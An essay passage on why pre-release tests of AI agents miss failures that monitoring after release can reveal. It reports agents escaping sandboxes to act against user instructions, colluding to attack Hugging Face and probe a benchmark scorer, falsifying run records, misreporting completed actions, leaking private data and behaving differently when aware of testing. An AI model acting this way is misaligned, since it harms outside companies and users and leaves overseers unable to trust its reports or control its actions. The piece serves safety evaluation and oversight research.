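Customers may run the model in a scaffold the tester never tried, with different tools and a different summariser. Users add and withdraw instructions midway through a job. Summaries of real coding sessions lost about a fifth of the constraints users had stated. Memory persists between jobs, so a wrong note can affect runs weeks later. Strangers and other agents send the agent messages. Developers also update their models and scaffolds, and the old test results then describe a version nobody uses any more.

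In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied six agents under many of these conditions. They built the agents with OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold, and ran two on Claude Opus 4.6 and four on Kimi K2.5. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account, access to a chat server and memory files it could edit, including those that held its operating instructions. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers worked with the agents and tried to make them fail. The team upgraded the scaffold partway through the study.

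In one case, a researcher who was not the agent's owner emailed it a secret and then asked it to delete the message. The agent had no tool for deleting email. After repeated requests, it got the researcher's approval to reset its whole email setup, did so, and reported that the secret was gone. The reset had only cut off the agent's own access to its mail, and the owner could still see the message on the email provider's website. Anyone who judged the run by the agent's report would have recorded a success.

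Another agent refused to reveal a social security number from its owner's email when a researcher asked for it directly, but disclosed it while handling a broader request about the emails. A short question test like the first request would have recorded only the refusal.

The two Claude agents also responded differently when a researcher asked each of them to move a file. One complied and the other refused. The one that refused later warned the other on the chat server, and they agreed on a more cautious policy. Contact between the agents made them safer in this case, but it also means that a test of one agent alone may not show how it will behave later.

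Shapira and colleagues showed that such failures can happen, but did not try to estimate how common they are. The participants were looking for weaknesses, and the scaffold was an early version in which scheduled tasks often failed to start. The study also gives a reason to be careful with tests that find no failures, because several researchers tried to impersonate an agent's owner and failed before one succeeded. The rule of three applies to runs drawn at random from ordinary use, but an attacker chooses the inputs and can keep trying.

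### Awareness of being tested

A model may recognise that it is in a test and behave differently as a result. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. A short question can be recognisable as a test because few real users put a rule and a temptation side by side and ask for (a) or (b). A long test looks more like work but contains more details that can look wrong. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* mentions inconsistent tool responses, synthetic data and obstacles that seem designed to test a particular behaviour. An environment that looked realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify as artificial.

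Running more trials does not solve the problem. If a model recognises 80% of trials as tests and never breaks a rule in those, only 60 of 300 clean runs provide evidence about its behaviour in use. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of 5% on its rate of rule-breaking, instead of 1%. The tester cannot easily tell which 60 runs those are, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

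Tests can also overstate how often deployed agents ignore warnings. OpenAI studied models with high rates of metagaming, which means reasoning about how someone may be grading or overseeing them. These models respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. The company's experiments suggest that this is partly due to how models interpret the test's purpose. A model that interprets the test as a hacking test, for instance, might treat a warning as part of the puzzle. Models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in production, so the test was useful for comparing models, but its violation rates were a poor estimate of those in production.

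Evaluation awareness appears to be increasing. OpenAI's summary of its GPT-6.2 Astra tests, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of it than in GPT-6 Astra. The two models performed similarly on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. thezvi infers that OpenAI is losing ground, since tests probably become more misleading as models improve. That is plausible, but the comparison of warnings in tests and production shows that an aware model can also look worse in a test than in use.

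The same uncertainty affects results that look alarming. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity work before its release. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the model carried out an unsanctioned attack on simulated software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs it reasoned that an action was out of scope and went ahead anyway. AISI noted that the model's awareness of the simulation could have influenced its behaviour, and OpenAI's standard safeguards were off. The 29.2% rate therefore doesn't predict how often the model would launch such attacks when customers use it, though the runs do show it disregarding its instructions.

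GPT-5.5 made no such attacks, but AISI gave it a smaller set of tests. If that set had only 30 runs, zero attacks would be compatible with a true rate of almost 10%.

Building tests from real work can make them harder for agents to recognise. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast of misaligned behaviour made by simulating deployment with the company's internal Codex traffic. This traffic should contain fewer artificial clues than an invented scenario, but OpenAI's internal work may differ from its customers' work.

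### Failures that appeared only in longer work

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on its own for very long periods and had recently disproved a conjecture in geometry. OpenAI gave a limited group of staff access to the model and monitored its work. The company paused access after the model behaved in unwanted ways that the existing pre-deployment tests had not captured.

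In one incident, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The user had told it to post its results only to Slack, an internal messaging service, but the contest's instructions asked for a public submission on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's instructions, although it had to get out of its restricted environment to do so.

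The model took about an hour to find a way out. Earlier models had given up on the submission, so their good record was partly due to a lack of persistence. A test that stopped after 30 minutes would have found no violation by any of the models, and a tester might have concluded that the new model respected the restriction as well as the old ones did.

In another incident, the model got around a control through a series of steps that could each look acceptable alone, so a short question about any one of them could have produced a reassuring answer. OpenAI's new monitoring system reviews the whole run, and can pause it and alert the user.

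The company also turned the incidents into new tests. It reports that improvements on these tests led to safer behaviour in production, which is the kind of evidence needed to show that a test has predictive validity. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and that training them to remember helped them stay aligned for longer. The post gives no rates for either result, so the size of the improvements is unclear.

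To check the monitoring system, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. However, the model does not always repeat its earlier action in a replay, and replays cover only situations that have already caused trouble.

### An attack that began in a test

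In the 20 July 2026 post, OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of its safeguards since restoring internal access several weeks earlier. This statement was about internal use. Between 11 and 13 July, agents in a separate OpenAI evaluation had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the incident over six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a specified weakness in a program. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, mainly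 to find out how the benchmark's scorer worked.

The tasks contributed to this behaviour. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. Agents given an impossible task looked for ways to cheat and found one another in the process. A tester who used only solvable tasks might not have seen this behaviour.

The agents knew they were in a benchmark but still attacked a real company. They also believed that a scorer would read the records of their runs to check how they had reached their answers, though OpenAI's version had no such check. Because of this belief, many agents tried to make their records misleading. Awareness of a test can therefore cause misconduct as well as suppress it.

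The incident also shows that a single failure rate can mislead. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the 700 attackers were 3.5% of them. They were nearly 60% of the agents that used the message board. Among the 533 that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. An agent's risk of joining depended heavily on what the others were doing, so even thousands of clean runs by isolated agents could not have set an upper limit on the risk for agents in contact with one another. The agents' ExploitGym scores count solved tasks, so they would not have revealed the attack either.

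The results do not apply directly to public products. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public, but OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally screen its cybersecurity work.

Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse, or how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation, including causes in training, could take weeks or months.

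### A release that tests stopped

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests, the model did not accurately disclose its actions.

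Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* notes that GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor at completing complex tasks. It was also less likely to stop before finishing a difficult job. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off between this persistence and the risk of unauthorised actions. An agent that gives up at every obstacle rarely breaks rules, but it also finishes little work. If OpenAI had looked only at completed tasks, GPT-6.1 Astra would have seemed ready for release.

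This is good evidence that tests before release can find a serious problem in time, but weaker evidence that they can predict how often it will occur. OpenAI never gave the model to customers, so nobody can compare the test results with the model's behaviour in ordinary use, and the same will be true whenever a company acts on a bad test result.

According to OpenAI's summary of its tests, as quoted by thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra, from the previous release, to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. OpenAI released both models anyway. A test can show that a tendency has grown, but the company has to decide how much of it is acceptable.

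### What observation after release adds

Observing agents after release covers the work customers bring, in their own scaffolds, and far more of it than any test. If an agent fails in one run in 10,000, a test of 300 runs has a 3% chance of including a failure. If customers run the agent 10,000 times a day, there is a 63% chance of at least one failure on the first day and a 95% chance within three days.

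The company still has to find the serious failures among its agent's runs. If 10 of a day's 10,000 runs contain one, a monitor that catches 80% of failures and raises a false alarm in 1% of good runs will raise about 108 alerts, of which only eight are real. Making the monitor less sensitive would spare the company's reviewers some false alarms, but the monitor would miss more failures. OpenAI faced this choice with its long-running model. It made the first version of its safeguards deliberately conservative, then tuned them to interrupt users less often.

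Some failures are hard to detect by monitoring. If an agent falsely reports that it has deleted a file and nobody checks, the run looks like a success. A developer may also be unable to see what an agent does on a customer's systems. And monitoring covers only situations that have already arisen.

Even complete access to the records may not be enough. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident, many of them millions of tokens long, which they estimate covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified records of some of their actions, though only in small trials that were easy to spot.

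The investigators could not read so much text themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record they were reading. The team spent roughly $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided, so few companies could examine every suspicious run this way.

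Observation can also come too late. On 20 September 2026, an agent in a training run at OpenAI reached a public chatbot although it was supposed to work offline. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint. If customers started 10,000 runs a day, about 1,000 more would begin in two and a half hours. Some actions are also irreversible. OpenAI quickly closed the unauthorised GitHub submission, but other contestants had already seen it and used its method.

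### Why test before release

Tests before release are good at finding common failures. If an agent breaks a rule in 5% of runs, a test of 100 independent runs has a 99.4% chance of showing it at least once. Without the test, the first 10,000 runs by customers would include about 500 violations. Testers can also create situations that are rare in ordinary use but would do great harm, using a copy of the system so that mistakes affect only the copy. Tests can also compare two versions fairly by giving them the same jobs, whereas customers may give a new model different work.

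OpenAI concludes that companies need both, and recommends starting with limited, monitored access that they can pause or withdraw. A developer willing to risk about one failure a day, for example, could use the rule of three to estimate how quickly to expand access.

1. After 300 test runs without a failure, the limit is 1%, so the developer allows 100 runs a day.
2. After 27 days without a failure, it has a total of 3,000 clean runs. The limit is now 0.1%, and it allows 1,000 runs a day.
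3. After another 27 days, it has 30,000 clean runs and a limit of 0.01%, so it allows 10,000 a day.

This plan takes 54 days and costs much less than 30,000 test runs, since customers want most of the work done anyway. But the limits hold only if the runs are independent, the monitor catches every failure and the later work resembles the earlier work. If the developer updates the model or changes the summariser, they have to restart the count of clean runs. For a failure that is unacceptable even once, such as an attack on another company, one a day is far too many, and the developer has to make the action impossible rather than wait to see how often it happens.
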